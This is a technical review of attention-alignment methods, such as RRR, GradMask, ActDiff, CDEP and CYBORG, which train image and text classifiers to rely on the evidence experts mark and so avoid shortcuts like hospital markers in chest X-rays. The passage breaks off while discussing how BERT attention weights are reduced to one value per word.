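# Aligning model attention with expert attention: methods, annotation costs, tests of robustness and transfer across tasks

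## What correcting a model's attention means

Attention alignment is a family of methods for training a neural network to base its outputs on the evidence a human expert would use. Ordinary supervised training gives the network an input and the right answer. Attention alignment adds a record of which parts of the input a person marked or looked at, and penalises the network for drawing on other parts. Researchers have tried it on medical scans, everyday photographs, text, and models that combine images with language. They want explanations people can follow and models that keep working when the data change.

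In an invented example, two hospitals each contribute 1,000 chest X-rays to a training set for pneumonia. At the first, which treats severe cases, 900 of the patients have pneumonia; at the second, 100 do. Technicians at the first hospital place a small metal marker in the corner of every image. A classifier that ignores the lungs and outputs "pneumonia" whenever the marker appears is right on 1,800 of the 2,000 images. It is also right on 90 percent of new images from the same two hospitals, so the usual test does not reveal that it relies on the marker. At a third hospital, which does not use the marker, the classifier misses every case of pneumonia.

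Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2 percent of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking the images' pneumonia risk by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network trained to detect pneumonia on both collections reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Another network, trained to identify the hospital, was correct for more than 99.9 percent of the Mount Sinai and NIH images, and its heatmaps highlighted the metal token that technicians place in the corner.

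The marker is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used. The standard definition, from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), describes shortcuts as decision rules that do well on benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists pen marks beside skin lesions, the patient's position in COVID-19 detection, and chest drains in images of collapsed lungs. Chest drains treat the collapse, so a model that relies on them mostly detects patients whom doctors have already diagnosed.

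More labels of the same kind do not help, because the marker and the lungs indicate the same label on most training images. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, retells a story about a father who points out sports cars from a bridge and a son who concludes that every red car is a sports car. An expert's marks on the input are meant to give the model the kind of explanation the boy lacked.

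### Attention weights and attribution maps

"Attention" has a technical sense and a loose one, and the two cause a good deal of confusion. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language and vision models, cuts an image into patches (often a 14-by-14 grid, so 196 of them) and recomputes a vector for each patch at every layer. Attention weights are the numbers that set how much each patch draws on each other patch in that step. The network computes a raw score $e_i$ for every patch $i$ and turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

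$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp e_i}{\sum_k \exp e_k}$$

These weights are part of the computation. An attribution map, also known as a saliency map or heatmap, is something an analyst computes about the model: a score for each part of the input, estimating how much that part influenced the output. Convolutional networks, which most of the older X-ray studies use, have attribution maps even when they have no attention weights. The most direct recipe is to cover part $i$ and record the change in output,

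$$f(x) - f(x \text{ with part } i \text{ covered}).$$

A method that needs less computation multiplies each pixel's value by the gradient, which measures how strongly the output would respond to a small change in that pixel. The product estimates how much the pixel contributed to this particular output.

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, explain why attention weights are a poor substitute for such a map. The weights describe one point in the computation, and by then each vector may already contain information from elsewhere in the input. In the X-ray classifier, a lung patch could take in information from the marker in the second layer and then receive nearly all the weight in the tenth. A picture of the tenth layer's weights would show a lung, even though the output still depended on the marker.

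Experiments on text classifiers partly support this. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compared attention weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. The weights often did not correlate with these measures, and a completely different set of weights could often produce the same prediction. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) altered the weights inside trained classifiers and concluded that attention is only a noisy predictor of importance. Much of this debate concerned small recurrent networks with a single attention layer, on tasks where even random weights do little harm. In larger models, attention matters more to the computation, even where a map of it reveals little about whether the answer is right. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that in models of three to seven billion parameters, the concentration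 of attention had almost no correlation with correctness (0.001), but masking the top 30 percent of patches cut accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 percentage points.

### Whose attention the map records

An expert attention map records which parts of an input a trained person used or looked at. A radiologist can draw a mask around a lesion or, more quickly, a box. In text, an annotator highlights the words that justify the label, which are called a rationale. An eye tracker records a gaze trace, which is a series of fixations (brief pauses of the eye on one spot). A mask and a gaze trace can differ even for the same radiologist and image, because the mask marks where the radiologist decided the evidence lies, while the trace also includes places they searched and dismissed.

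Much of the evidence on attention alignment comes from non-experts, including crowd workers paid online and people freely viewing pictures with no diagnosis to make. In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, for instance, Knights (2026) tuned a vision transformer on fixation maps from SALICON, a dataset built on everyday photographs.

Where people look also depends on what they are doing. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, tracked the eyes of 49 undergraduates over 200 photographs. One group described each scene, and the other said what a person in the picture was paying attention to. The two groups' average gaze maps had a rank correlation of 0.658. Two individuals doing the same task agreed much less, at about 0.25 to 0.27, so the "human" map is a rather imprecise target. Success with maps like these shows that human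 gaze can change a network's maps, but not whether a radiologist's marks would improve a pneumonia classifier. A result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who supplied the attention.

### The training objective

Most of the methods fit one template, which Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, write in roughly this form:

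$$L = L_{\text{task}}\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \lambda \, L_{\text{align}}\big(m_\theta(x), e(x)\big)$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's output for input $x$, $y$ is the correct label, $m_\theta(x)$ is the model's map and $e(x)$ is the expert's. The task loss is the usual penalty for wrong answers, and the alignment loss grows as the two maps disagree. The weight λ sets how much the alignment loss counts relative to the task loss. At zero, the expert's map has no effect on training, and at a very high value the network may match the expert's map but classify badly. The model's map can consist of attention weights or attributions, and the expert can mark either what the model should use or what it should not.

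The formula penalizes the map, not the marker's influence on the output, so training can lower the penalty without removing that influence. Suppose the alignment loss adds up the squared gradients outside the lungs. Training can reduce it by making the output depend on the lungs, as the designer intends, or by flattening the model's response around the marker's usual brightness. In the second case, making the marker slightly lighter or darker no longer changes the output, so the gradient there drops to nearly zero and the map stops highlighting the marker. Removing the marker would still flip the answer. Bastings and Filippova describe the underlying weakness, saturation, as a known problem of gradient maps, and some attribution methods exist largely to avoid it.

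### Plausibility and faithfulness

Plausibility is how closely an attribution map agrees with the expert's map. Faithfulness is how accurately the attribution map shows what the model's output depends on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility a little more broadly, as how convincing an explanation is to people, and warn against treating it as evidence of faithfulness.

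For the marker classifier, a map that highlights the corner is faithful but implausible, and it is the more useful map because it reveals the fault. A map that highlights the lungs is plausible but unfaithful, and would give a doctor more reason to trust a faulty classifier. An alignment loss trains directly for plausibility but does not train for faithfulness.

Expert judgement cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who could judge this would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Testing faithfulness requires changing the input and observing the output. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any simple description of a complicated computation will be wrong somewhere.

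*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) measures both properties in medical vision-language models. It compares heatmaps with radiologists' masks and with deliberately misplaced boxes, then covers the image patch by patch to see which patches affect the answer. Every vision-language model in the audit failed at least one test. The classifiers trained specifically on chest X-rays passed them all, so good maps are possible.

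### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

After training with an alignment loss, the map may change, the predictions may change, and accuracy may rise on shifted data, which differ from the training set in a known way. Accuracy on shifted data is called out-of-distribution accuracy, and accuracy on data like the training set is called in-distribution accuracy.

A model's map can change without its predictions changing, as the flattened gradient illustrates. Friedrich and colleagues give an example using skin-lesion images in which a coloured patch was the known shortcut. One method penalised the model when its heatmap, produced by a technique called Grad-CAM, highlighted the patch. The Grad-CAM score for the patch area fell from 35.2 to 0.9 percent, but test accuracy stayed at 88.4 percent. Grad-CAM was the guided attribution, meaning the one that the alignment loss trains on. LIME, a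 non-guided attribution used only to check the result, still gave the patch area 34.7 percent, down from 63.6. The model had probably changed, but much less than the guided map suggests.

A correction that changes a model's predictions may still not improve them on shifted data. Suppose the correction breaks the dependence on the corner marker, so that covering the marker no longer changes the output. The network can switch to the exposure at the edge of the image, which may identify the hospital equally well, and be no more accurate at the third hospital. Friedrich and colleagues saw a hint of such a switch in the skin images. After they penalised the patches, the maps highlighted dark corners, which nobody had listed as a shortcut.

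Tuning brought the attention maps of Knights's model closer to human fixations on five measures. It also beat a control model trained in the same way on real maps paired with the wrong images. Accuracy stayed level on ordinary photographs, on corrupted ones and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs unlike the training set, where the Bayes factor favoured "no difference" by 89 to 1. Knights fairly presents this as alignment without loss of accuracy, but there was no gain in robustness either. *CAMAL* (2026), which supervises attention with segmentation masks, improved accuracy in most of its comparisons with unsupervised training, but still suggests that such supervision may benefit attention more than task performance. Accuracy can also improve without better maps. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) reports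 X-ray models whose accuracy under distribution shift rose while their maps got no better.

In-distribution accuracy does not show whether a correction has worked, and it can be higher because of the fault being corrected. Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia cases were spread across two hospital systems. When both systems had equal rates of pneumonia, AUC was 0.739 on new images from those systems and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When almost all the cases came from one system, Mount Sinai, AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from the two systems and fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana. A successful correction may therefore lower the in-distribution score, which is the one developers usually watch.

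### Checks before any correction

Before paying a radiologist to draw masks, it is worth checking whether the model uses the suspected shortcut. The easiest way is to cover the suspect region and see whether the output changes. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, studied an image classifier whose heatmaps for "horse" centred on a source tag in the lower left corner, present in about a fifth of the horse pictures. Cutting out the tag weakened the "horse" output considerably, while the output of a neural network trained for the same task barely changed. However, Bastings and Filippova note that a picture with a hole in it is unlike anything in the training data, and the output may drop for that reason alone. Covering an equally large region elsewhere gives a baseline.

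Pasting the region into an image of another class is a stronger check, because it shows whether the feature is enough to produce the answer. When Lapuschkin and colleagues added the source tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from "car" to "horse". For the invented classifier, the same check would be to paste the marker onto X-rays of healthy patients. *RoentMod* (2025) extends the idea to features that can't be cut and pasted. It uses a generative model to add one disease finding to a chest X-ray, then looks for changes in unrelated predictions. All the models it tested showed some changes of this kind. For example, adding fluid in the lungs changed the predicted probability of a hernia.

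The last check needs a test set in which the association is reversed. If the marker appears on 100 of 1,000 pneumonia images and 900 of 1,000 healthy ones, the marker classifier's accuracy falls from 90 percent to 10, while that of a classifier that uses the lungs should stay about the same. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used a milder version, in which a patch that gave away the label in training became random at test time. Building such a set requires labels showing which images contain the shortcut, and those labels can be poor. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, inspected five images by eye and found that three contained a chest drain that the automatic labels had missed.

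A mask may be unable to correct even a confirmed shortcut, because a spatial correction penalises only evidence outside the region the expert marks. It can work on the corner marker but often not on a chest drain, which runs into the space beside the collapsed lung, where a radiologist would mark the disease. Age and sex have no location. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020) showed that networks can recover both from an X-ray and tend to exploit them when they correlate with the diagnosis. In a heart-failure task with training data skewed towards older patients, a transfer-learning approach raised AUC from 0.66 to 0.84.

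Some shortcuts are hard to classify as either local or spread across the image. Pedersen and colleagues examined MedCLIP, a vision-language model for chest X-rays, and found patterns in its early layers that resembled scanner noise across the whole image. But the images from one of the scanners also had an "R" in the corner, and the analysis could not separate the effect of the noise from that of the letter. Hospital identity is also hard to classify. In the network that Zech and colleagues trained to name the hospital, an average of 35.7 of 49 image subregions could each identify an NIH image with at least 95 percent certainty. Each subregion draws on an area wider than its own square, so the count probably overstates how local the signal is. Still, penalising attention to the corner token would leave the network many other cues to the hospital, some of them likely inside the lungs.

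## Penalising misplaced evidence in image classifiers

One way to train a classifier to ignore the corner marker is to add a loss term that rises with the marker's influence and that an optimiser can reduce. Researchers have based this term on input gradients, activations inside the network and heatmaps computed just before the output. Others change the training images instead of the loss. Each choice measures influence imperfectly, and these imperfections explain much of how each method fails.

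### Penalising the input gradient

Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), the method of Ross and colleagues, starts from an annotation matrix $A$ with a row for each training image and a column for each pixel. An entry $A_{nd}=1$ means that pixel $d$ should not matter for image $n$, and a zero means that the annotator has no objection to it. Training then minimises

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

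where $\hat y_{nk}$ is the network's probability for class $k$ on image $n$. The left-hand term is the task loss, here cross-entropy, and the right-hand term discourages large weights $\theta_i$. The alignment loss is in the middle. For each marked pixel, it measures how fast the log-probabilities, summed over all classes, change as the pixel changes, then squares the result. An image that nobody has annotated has a row of zeros and adds nothing.

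Ross and colleagues considered rewarding large gradients on the right pixels but decided against it. A confident classifier's gradients can legitimately be small everywhere, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be on the lungs.

A logistic classifier with two features shows how the penalty behaves. Let $x_1$ be the evidence in the lungs and $x_2$ the decoy, with $p = \sigma(v x_1 + w x_2 + b)$ as the probability of pneumonia, where $\sigma$ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The two log-probabilities are $\log p$ and $\log(1-p)$. Their derivatives with respect to the decoy are $(1-p)w$ and $-pw$, which add up to $(1-2p)w$. The penalty on the decoy is therefore

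$$\big((1-2p)\,w\big)^2.$$

With $p = 0.9$ and a decoy weight of $w = 2$, the penalty is $(-0.8 \times 2)^2 = 2.56$. Reducing the weight to 0.5 at the same $p$ lowers it to 0.16, as intended. At $p = 0.5$ the penalty is zero for any $w$.

The penalty therefore does not reduce the decoy weight $w$ when the classifier is undecided about an image, although the decoy affects the probability most there. The slope of $p$ with respect to the decoy is $p(1-p)w$, which for $w = 2$ is 0.5 at $p = 0.5$ and only 0.18 at $p = 0.9$. Early in training, when most outputs are near 0.5, the penalty has little effect. It grows as the classifier becomes confident, but by then the classifier may already have learned the decoy.

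The zero also lets the optimiser lower the penalty without changing $w$. Reducing $p$ from 0.9 to 0.6 while $w$ stays at 2 gives $(-0.2 \times 2)^2 = 0.16$, the same penalty as with the smaller weight. This raises the cross-entropy on a correct answer from 0.11 to 0.51, but if λ is large enough, the drop in the penalty term outweighs that increase. This fits Ross and colleagues' finding that the network did no better than random guessing when they set λ too high.

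λ is also hard to choose because developers normally pick the setting with the best accuracy on held-out validation data. If those data contain the same decoy, a model that relies on it can still score well. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the cross-entropy and the penalty are of similar size. In most of their experiments this meant a value of 1,000, and it made little difference if one term was ten times larger than the other.

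Their best-known test is Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a 4-by-4 grey square in a randomly chosen corner. In training, the shade of the square is 255 minus 25 times the digit, so every 3 has a square of shade 180. At test time the shades are random. A small network reached 99.6 percent accuracy on the training images but 55 percent on the test images, compared with 96 percent for the same network on ordinary digits. When the squares were marked in $A$, test accuracy rose to the level reached on ordinary digits.

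This is close to the easiest case to correct, because the square never overlaps the digit, the mask is exact, and the digit alone is enough to determine the answer. The penalty can work with few annotations. On a toy set of 5-by-5 coloured images that two rules could classify equally well, Ross and colleagues switched the network from one rule to the other by annotating about 1,000 images. Fifty were enough when they put annotated images in every training batch.

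They also tested the penalty without an annotator. After training a network, they marked the pixels with the largest gradients as irrelevant and trained another network, which had to use different evidence. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition recovered the ordinary accuracy, but by the last repetition some networks had begun to use the squares again. Someone still has to decide which network uses the right evidence.

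### GradMask and the contrast between classes

Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019), in *GradMask*, changed the quantity inside the gradient. Their annotator outlines a lesion or organ, and the loss penalises everything outside the outline. For two classes with logits $\hat y_0$ and $\hat y_1$ (the raw scores that the network later converts to probabilities), the penalty is

$$\Big\|\frac{\partial\,|\hat y_1-\hat y_0|}{\partial x}\cdot(1-x_{\text{seg}})\Big\|_2$$

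where $x_{\text{seg}}$ is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside it. A pixel that raises both scores equally cannot change the decision, so it goes unpenalised. In the logistic example the contrast between the logits is $v x_1 + w x_2 + b$, and the penalty on the decoy is simply $|w|$. It is 2 for the larger weight and 0.5 for the smaller one at any level of confidence, which removes the gap at $p = 0.5$. The price is that this form works only for two classes.

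Simpson and colleagues tested it on medical scans with very small training sets, repeating each experiment with 20 random seeds. With 128 training samples, the mean AUC rose from 0.809 to 0.836 on liver images and from 0.776 to 0.783 on pancreatic tumours. With 64 heart images, it rose from 0.864 to 0.877. On brain tumours it fell from 0.826 to 0.798, which conflicts with the paper's summary of a 1 to 3 percent improvement. The standard deviations, between 0.017 and 0.042, are about as large as the changes, or larger, so these results are weak evidence either way.

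### Altered images and matched activations

One way to stop a network from relying on the marker is to remove it from the training images. Viviano and colleagues did this as a control experiment, shuffling all the pixels outside the expert's mask during training and then testing on whole images. Shuffling destroys any pattern in the background but keeps its range of brightness, whereas a black border would have added a new, consistent feature. A network trained this way cannot learn to use the marker, but it also does not learn to ignore it when it reappears in the test images.

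ActDiff, the method Viviano and colleagues proposed, trains on the whole image and uses the shuffled copy for comparison. Both versions go through the network, and the loss adds the distance between their activations at a chosen layer $l$:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\big\|o_l(x_{\text{masked}}) - o_l(x)\big\|_2$$

The distance grows if the marker changes the activations at that layer. Because ActDiff replaces the background entirely, a network cannot keep the distance small just by becoming insensitive to small changes around the marker's usual brightness. Like other corrections that rely on a mask, ActDiff still does not penalise a shortcut inside the outline.

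Viviano and colleagues compared the methods on 500 synthetic training images, in which the network had to tell one cross from two. A small box in the lower left or right corner indicated the correct answer in training and the wrong answer in the test images. Ordinary training produced an AUC of zero because the network relied on the box every time. Training on masked images solved the task, although the attribution maps still highlighted the box. ActDiff also solved it, and its maps highlighted the crosses instead. GradMask and RRR stopped the network from relying on the box, but they were unstable in training and never reached the best performance.

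Tuning may explain part of that last result. Viviano and colleagues searched values of λ only up to 10, while Ross and colleagues typically used 1,000, although the two scales are not strictly comparable. The ranking also changed on real X-rays with a shifted test set.

Another approach keeps the original images and adds corrected copies. Friedrich and colleagues tested these counterexamples on their own version of Decoy MNIST, replacing the marked pixels in each copy with random values. Accuracy rose from 78.9 percent to 98.9, matching accuracy on digits without decoys. When the masks covered only half of each decoy square, the gain fell from 20 points to 6.7 because the copies still contained the other half. RRR's gain barely changed with half-masks, falling from 19.9 points to 19.6, presumably because both halves have the same shade and a network that learns to ignore one tends to ignore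 the other.

### Contextual decomposition

Gradient penalties are expensive because training has to differentiate them again. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, avoid this with contextual decomposition explanation penalisation (CDEP). The method splits each activation into the part that came from a marked region and the part that came from everything else. If a unit's value is 5, for instance, 2 might come from a coloured patch beside a skin lesion and 3 from the rest of the picture. The algorithm carries the two amounts separately through every layer until the class score itself is a sum,

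$$g(x) = \beta(x) + \gamma(x),$$

with $\beta$ as the marked region's share. The alignment loss is the absolute difference between that share, rescaled like a probability, and a target the user chooses, which for a patch is zero.

Rieger and colleagues tested CDEP on photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign images contained coloured patches and none of the malignant ones did. A program located the patches, with no hand-drawn masks, by dividing each image into segments and picking out those whose colour was far from light skin. On test images without patches, AUC was 0.87 after ordinary training and 0.89 with CDEP. Discarding the training images with patches gave 0.88, nearly as good as the penalty. RRR reached only 0.75, but memory limits had forced Rieger and colleagues to use small batches and prevented a wide search of its settings. When Friedrich and colleagues ran both methods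 on a later edition of the same collection, neither improved accuracy on patch-free images (88.1 percent for RRR and 87.9 for CDEP, against 88.4 for ordinary training).

In ColorMNIST, each digit has its own colour in training, and the test set inverts the colours. No mask can separate this shortcut from the evidence, because the colour covers the same pixels as the digit. Rieger and colleagues used CDEP to penalise the contribution of single pixels, which carry colour but no shape, leaving the network free to use groups of pixels. Accuracy rose from 0.2 percent to 31.0 percent. RRR stayed at 0.2 percent, and expected gradients, another gradient method, reached 10.0 percent, which is chance for ten digits. CDEP removed some of the reliance on colour, but 31 percent is still poor for a digit classifier.

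A more serious doubt is whether the benefit of the CDEP penalty depends on correct masks. Friedrich and colleagues tested each method with arbitrary masks, small rectangles that touched neither the digit nor the decoy. With these masks, CDEP improved accuracy on the decoy digits by 17.8 points, compared with 18.2 with correct masks. On a similar set of clothing images, the improvements were 12.2 and 18.4 points. In these tests, much of the benefit therefore came from applying a penalty at all, even to an irrelevant region.

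### Matching a class activation map

The penalties so far mostly tell a network what to disregard. CYBORG, from Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2021), in *CYBORG*, asks it to match a map of what people found useful. It relies on the class activation map (CAM), a heatmap available in convolutional networks that average their last set of feature maps before classifying. Each feature map $f_i$ is a coarse grid showing where some learned pattern occurs, and the final layer has a weight $w_i^{(c)}$ for that pattern in class $c$. The CAM is the weighted sum

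$$s^{\text{model}} = \sum_i w_i^{(c)} f_i .$$

Training rescales this map and the human map to values between 0 and 1, shrinks the human map to the same grid, and minimises

$$L = -\alpha\log p(y) + (1-\alpha)\,\big\|s^{\text{human}} - s^{\text{model}}\big\|^2 .$$

In the notation used earlier, λ is $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, so the original setting of $\alpha = 0.5$ gives λ = 1. Boyd and colleagues chose CAM over the newer Grad-CAM because CAM needs only the forward pass through the network, while Grad-CAM also needs a backward pass for every map, which adds a lot of computation to training.

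The original task was to tell photographs of real faces from synthetic ones. Boyd and colleagues showed pairs of faces to 363 crowd workers, who chose which was real or fake and painted over the regions that supported their choice. The workers were right 69.2 percent of the time, so these are not really expert maps. The researchers kept only the annotations behind correct answers, which left 1,821 training images. The test set held 100,000 real faces and 600,000 synthetic ones from six image generators. In all four network designs, training with the human maps gave better results than ordinary training on the same images or on seven times as many.

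A larger study by Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2024), *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency*, added two tasks. One was to tell live irises from fakes such as printouts and patterned contact lenses, using maps drawn by untrained students and university staff. The other was to detect abnormal chest X-rays, using maps from the recorded gaze of five radiologists. The study also replaced the human maps with random noise, their inverse, or a plain blob in the centre of the image. The table gives the AUC for DenseNet-121, one of three network designs, averaged over ten training runs.

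| Map used in training | Synthetic faces | Fake irises | Abnormal X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.528 | 0.881 | 0.734 |
| Human, general setting | 0.619 | 0.911 | 0.756 |
| Human, tuned setting | 0.714 | 0.929 | 0.762 |
| Random noise | 0.559 | 0.889 | 0.699 |
| Inverted human | 0.460 | 0.823 | 0.444 |
| Central blob | 0.754 | 0.848 | 0.726 |

The largest gain was on faces, but it is the hardest to credit to human judgement, because the central blob did better than the human maps in all three designs. Boyd and colleagues point out that they had aligned and cropped the faces, so the blob covers the eyes, nose and mouth. For that task, the network apparently needed only to be guided towards the middle of the face.

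The human maps beat every substitute on irises and X-rays, which is better evidence that the maps' content mattered. The gains on X-rays were small, between 0.016 and 0.028 across the three designs with tuned settings. The tuned results call for some caution because, for each design and task, Boyd and colleagues tried 20 values of α with five measures of the distance between maps and picked the combination with the best validation AUC. Ordinary training had no comparable settings to search. The general setting, which is the same for all designs and tasks, gives a fairer comparison and shows smaller gains.

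By the study's estimate, ordinary training needed 5.3 to 6.1 times as many X-rays, and 2.4 to 2.6 times as many iris images, to match the tuned models. Boyd and colleagues had earlier tried putting the human maps into the images by blurring the regions that annotators had not marked. When repeated on the iris task, that approach gave AUCs of 0.883 to 0.891, barely above ordinary training and well below the 0.917 to 0.929 of the map-matching loss. Blurring discards whatever the annotators overlooked, which the loss leaves available to the model.

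### When the map moves and the decision does not

CAM matching supervises only the map for the correct class, so a network can satisfy it while still relying on misplaced evidence. A two-class network decides by comparing two scores, each computed from its own map. Suppose an X-ray's "pneumonia" map has a value of 1 at the lungs and 3 at the corner marker, and its "healthy" map is zero at both. The marker then supplies three quarters of the margin between the scores. Adding 6 at the lungs in both maps gives the pneumonia map 7 at the lungs and 3 at the marker, so it appears to rely mainly on the lungs. But the healthy map now has 6 at the lungs and 0 at the marker, so the differences between the maps are still 1 and 3, and the decision depends on the marker as much as before.

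Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *Divisive Decisions*, aimed to close this gap. They first deliberately trained networks to produce misleading maps by supplying false "human" maps that marked only the edges of each image. In most of their illustrations, the correct-class map moved to the edges. Subtracting the other class's map brought the chest or the area around the eyes back into view. This part of the work is based on a handful of example images.

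They then tested three losses, writing $h$ for the human map, $t$ for the map of the correct class and $f$ for the map of the incorrect class:

- Difference Salience matches $t - f$ to $h$.
- Per-class Salience matches $t$ to $h$ and $f$ to the inverse, $1-h$.
- Contrast Salience matches $t$ to $h$ and $f$ to $1-t$, so the two class maps must differ even where the network departs from the human map.

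All the networks were DenseNet-121 models, with ten training runs for each loss and equal weights on the loss terms. The face images came from the original CYBORG experiment. For irises, Piland and colleagues left one type of fake out of training and tested on it, repeating this for seven types. The X-ray test used 165,305 images from the same source as the training set.

| Loss | Chest X-rays | Fake irises | Synthetic faces |
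|---|---|---|---|
| CYBORG-style baseline | 0.866 | 0.786 | 0.602 |
| Difference Salience | 0.857 | 0.770 | 0.651 |
| Per-class Salience | 0.856 | 0.752 | 0.651 |
| Contrast Salience | 0.855 | 0.790 | 0.609 |

Two of the losses clearly helped on faces, but none helped on X-rays. Contrast Salience improved the average for every type of fake iris, but only by 0.001 to 0.006, with standard deviations of 0.014 to 0.062. On faces, Difference Salience raised AUC from 0.713 to 0.804 for images generated by StyleGAN2 but lowered it from 0.376 to 0.348 for those generated by StarGAN, on which every version did worse than chance.

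The baseline already includes human maps, so the experiment does not show how any of these losses compares with ordinary training. The baseline also uses CYBORG's original, untuned settings. In the 2024 study, tuning those settings raised the same network design to 0.714 on the same face task, well above the 0.651 reached with the new losses. Closing the loophole makes sense in theory, but searching over α and the distance measure appears to have improved accuracy more.

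### The neural harmonizer

A few years earlier, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, had tried map matching on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They compared 84 networks with human data on which parts of a picture matter for recognising an object, and found that the more accurate networks matched the human data less closely. Their training routine, the neural harmonizer, trains a network on both the labels and the human maps. The maps came from ClickMe, an online game in which players mark the parts of a picture that help identify an object. Fel and colleagues report that the routine improved both accuracy and the match with human data.

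*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats the finding, on three datasets including ClickMe, that accuracy and agreement with people diverge, but it restates the original work rather than independently replicating it. In later work in a different setting, the transformer that Knights tuned on human fixations agreed more with people but was no more accurate, which is less encouraging about improving both at once.

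### Choosing between the losses

The methods require different annotations. For RRR and CDEP, annotators mark only the evidence to disregard, and a simple program can often do this when the shortcut has a fixed place or colour. GradMask, ActDiff and masked training need an outline of everything relevant, because they treat everything outside it as misplaced. CAM matching needs the most detailed annotation, a graded map for each image. The stability entries in the table are based on the synthetic crosses of Viviano and colleagues, the decoy tests of Friedrich and colleagues, and the CYBORG experiments.

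| Method | Marks needed | Extra computation | Stability | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | Pixels to disregard | Second derivatives | Tolerant of λ on decoy digits, unstable on crosses | Gradient flattens, marker still matters |
| GradMask | Outline of relevant area | Second derivatives | Unstable on crosses | Same as RRR; two classes only |
| Masked training | Outline of relevant area | Almost none | Steady on crosses | Marker returns at test time |
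| ActDiff | Outline of relevant area | A second forward pass | Steady on crosses | Shortcut inside the outline |
| CDEP | Regions to disregard | A longer forward pass | Very large λ, occasional collapse | Arbitrary masks help nearly as much |
| CAM matching | Graded map of relevant area | A weighted sum | Similar maps across ten runs | Map moves, decision does not |

The second derivatives arise because RRR and GradMask put a gradient inside the loss. Reducing that loss requires computing how the gradient would change with every weight in the network. On decoy digits, Friedrich and colleagues found that 50 passes through the training data took 96 seconds with ordinary training and 492 with RRR. A version of RRR that penalises Grad-CAM heatmaps took 291 seconds, and the counterexample method took 178. The slowest method, which penalises influence functions (estimates of how changes to a training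 example would alter the model), took 1,009 seconds.

CDEP saves less time and memory than its design suggests. It took 451 seconds in the same comparison. In the timings that Rieger and colleagues published, it took 17.1 seconds per pass, against 11.2 for RRR, and used more memory. The savings come when developers freeze the early layers of a large pretrained network and train only the last few, since CDEP then needs no gradients for the frozen layers.

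Low sensitivity to λ matters most when there is no clean test set for choosing it. Friedrich and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 1,000,000 and found that RRR's accuracy varied least. CDEP and the influence-function method worked only with very high values, and both sometimes fell to chance accuracy. These two methods also failed to correct a network that had already trained for 50 passes on the decoys, whereas the other methods succeeded. This is a practical drawback because developers usually discover shortcuts after a model has been trained.

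Friedrich and colleagues also tested HINT, which, like CYBORG, rewards a network when its heatmap covers the right region. On decoy clothing pictures, accuracy was 58.2 percent with HINT, 58.3 percent with ordinary training and 89.4 percent with RRR. Because HINT does not penalise the use of wrong evidence, a network can raise its heatmap over the shirt and still use the grey square.

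## Supervising the attention weights of transformers

In a transformer, researchers can apply the alignment loss directly to the attention weights. The network already computes these weights, so penalising them avoids the second derivatives that make gradient penalties slow. Most of this work deals with text and uses BERT, a language model from 2018 that researchers fine-tune to classify sentences or short posts. BERT computes thousands of attention weights for even a short sentence, while a rationale has one mark per word, so researchers must reduce the weights to one value per word before comparing the two.

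### From 144 matrices to one value per word

BERT divides a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts a classification token in front of them. The standard version has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Each of these 144 heads produces a square matrix $A$, in which $A_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ places on token $j$. Because BERT predicts the label from the classification token's final vector, most researchers keep only that token's row, which has one value for every token in the text.

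In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) also averaged all the rows, which gives the attention each token receives from the whole text. In their hate-speech experiments, the average worked better than the classification token's row on English posts but worse on Portuguese ones.

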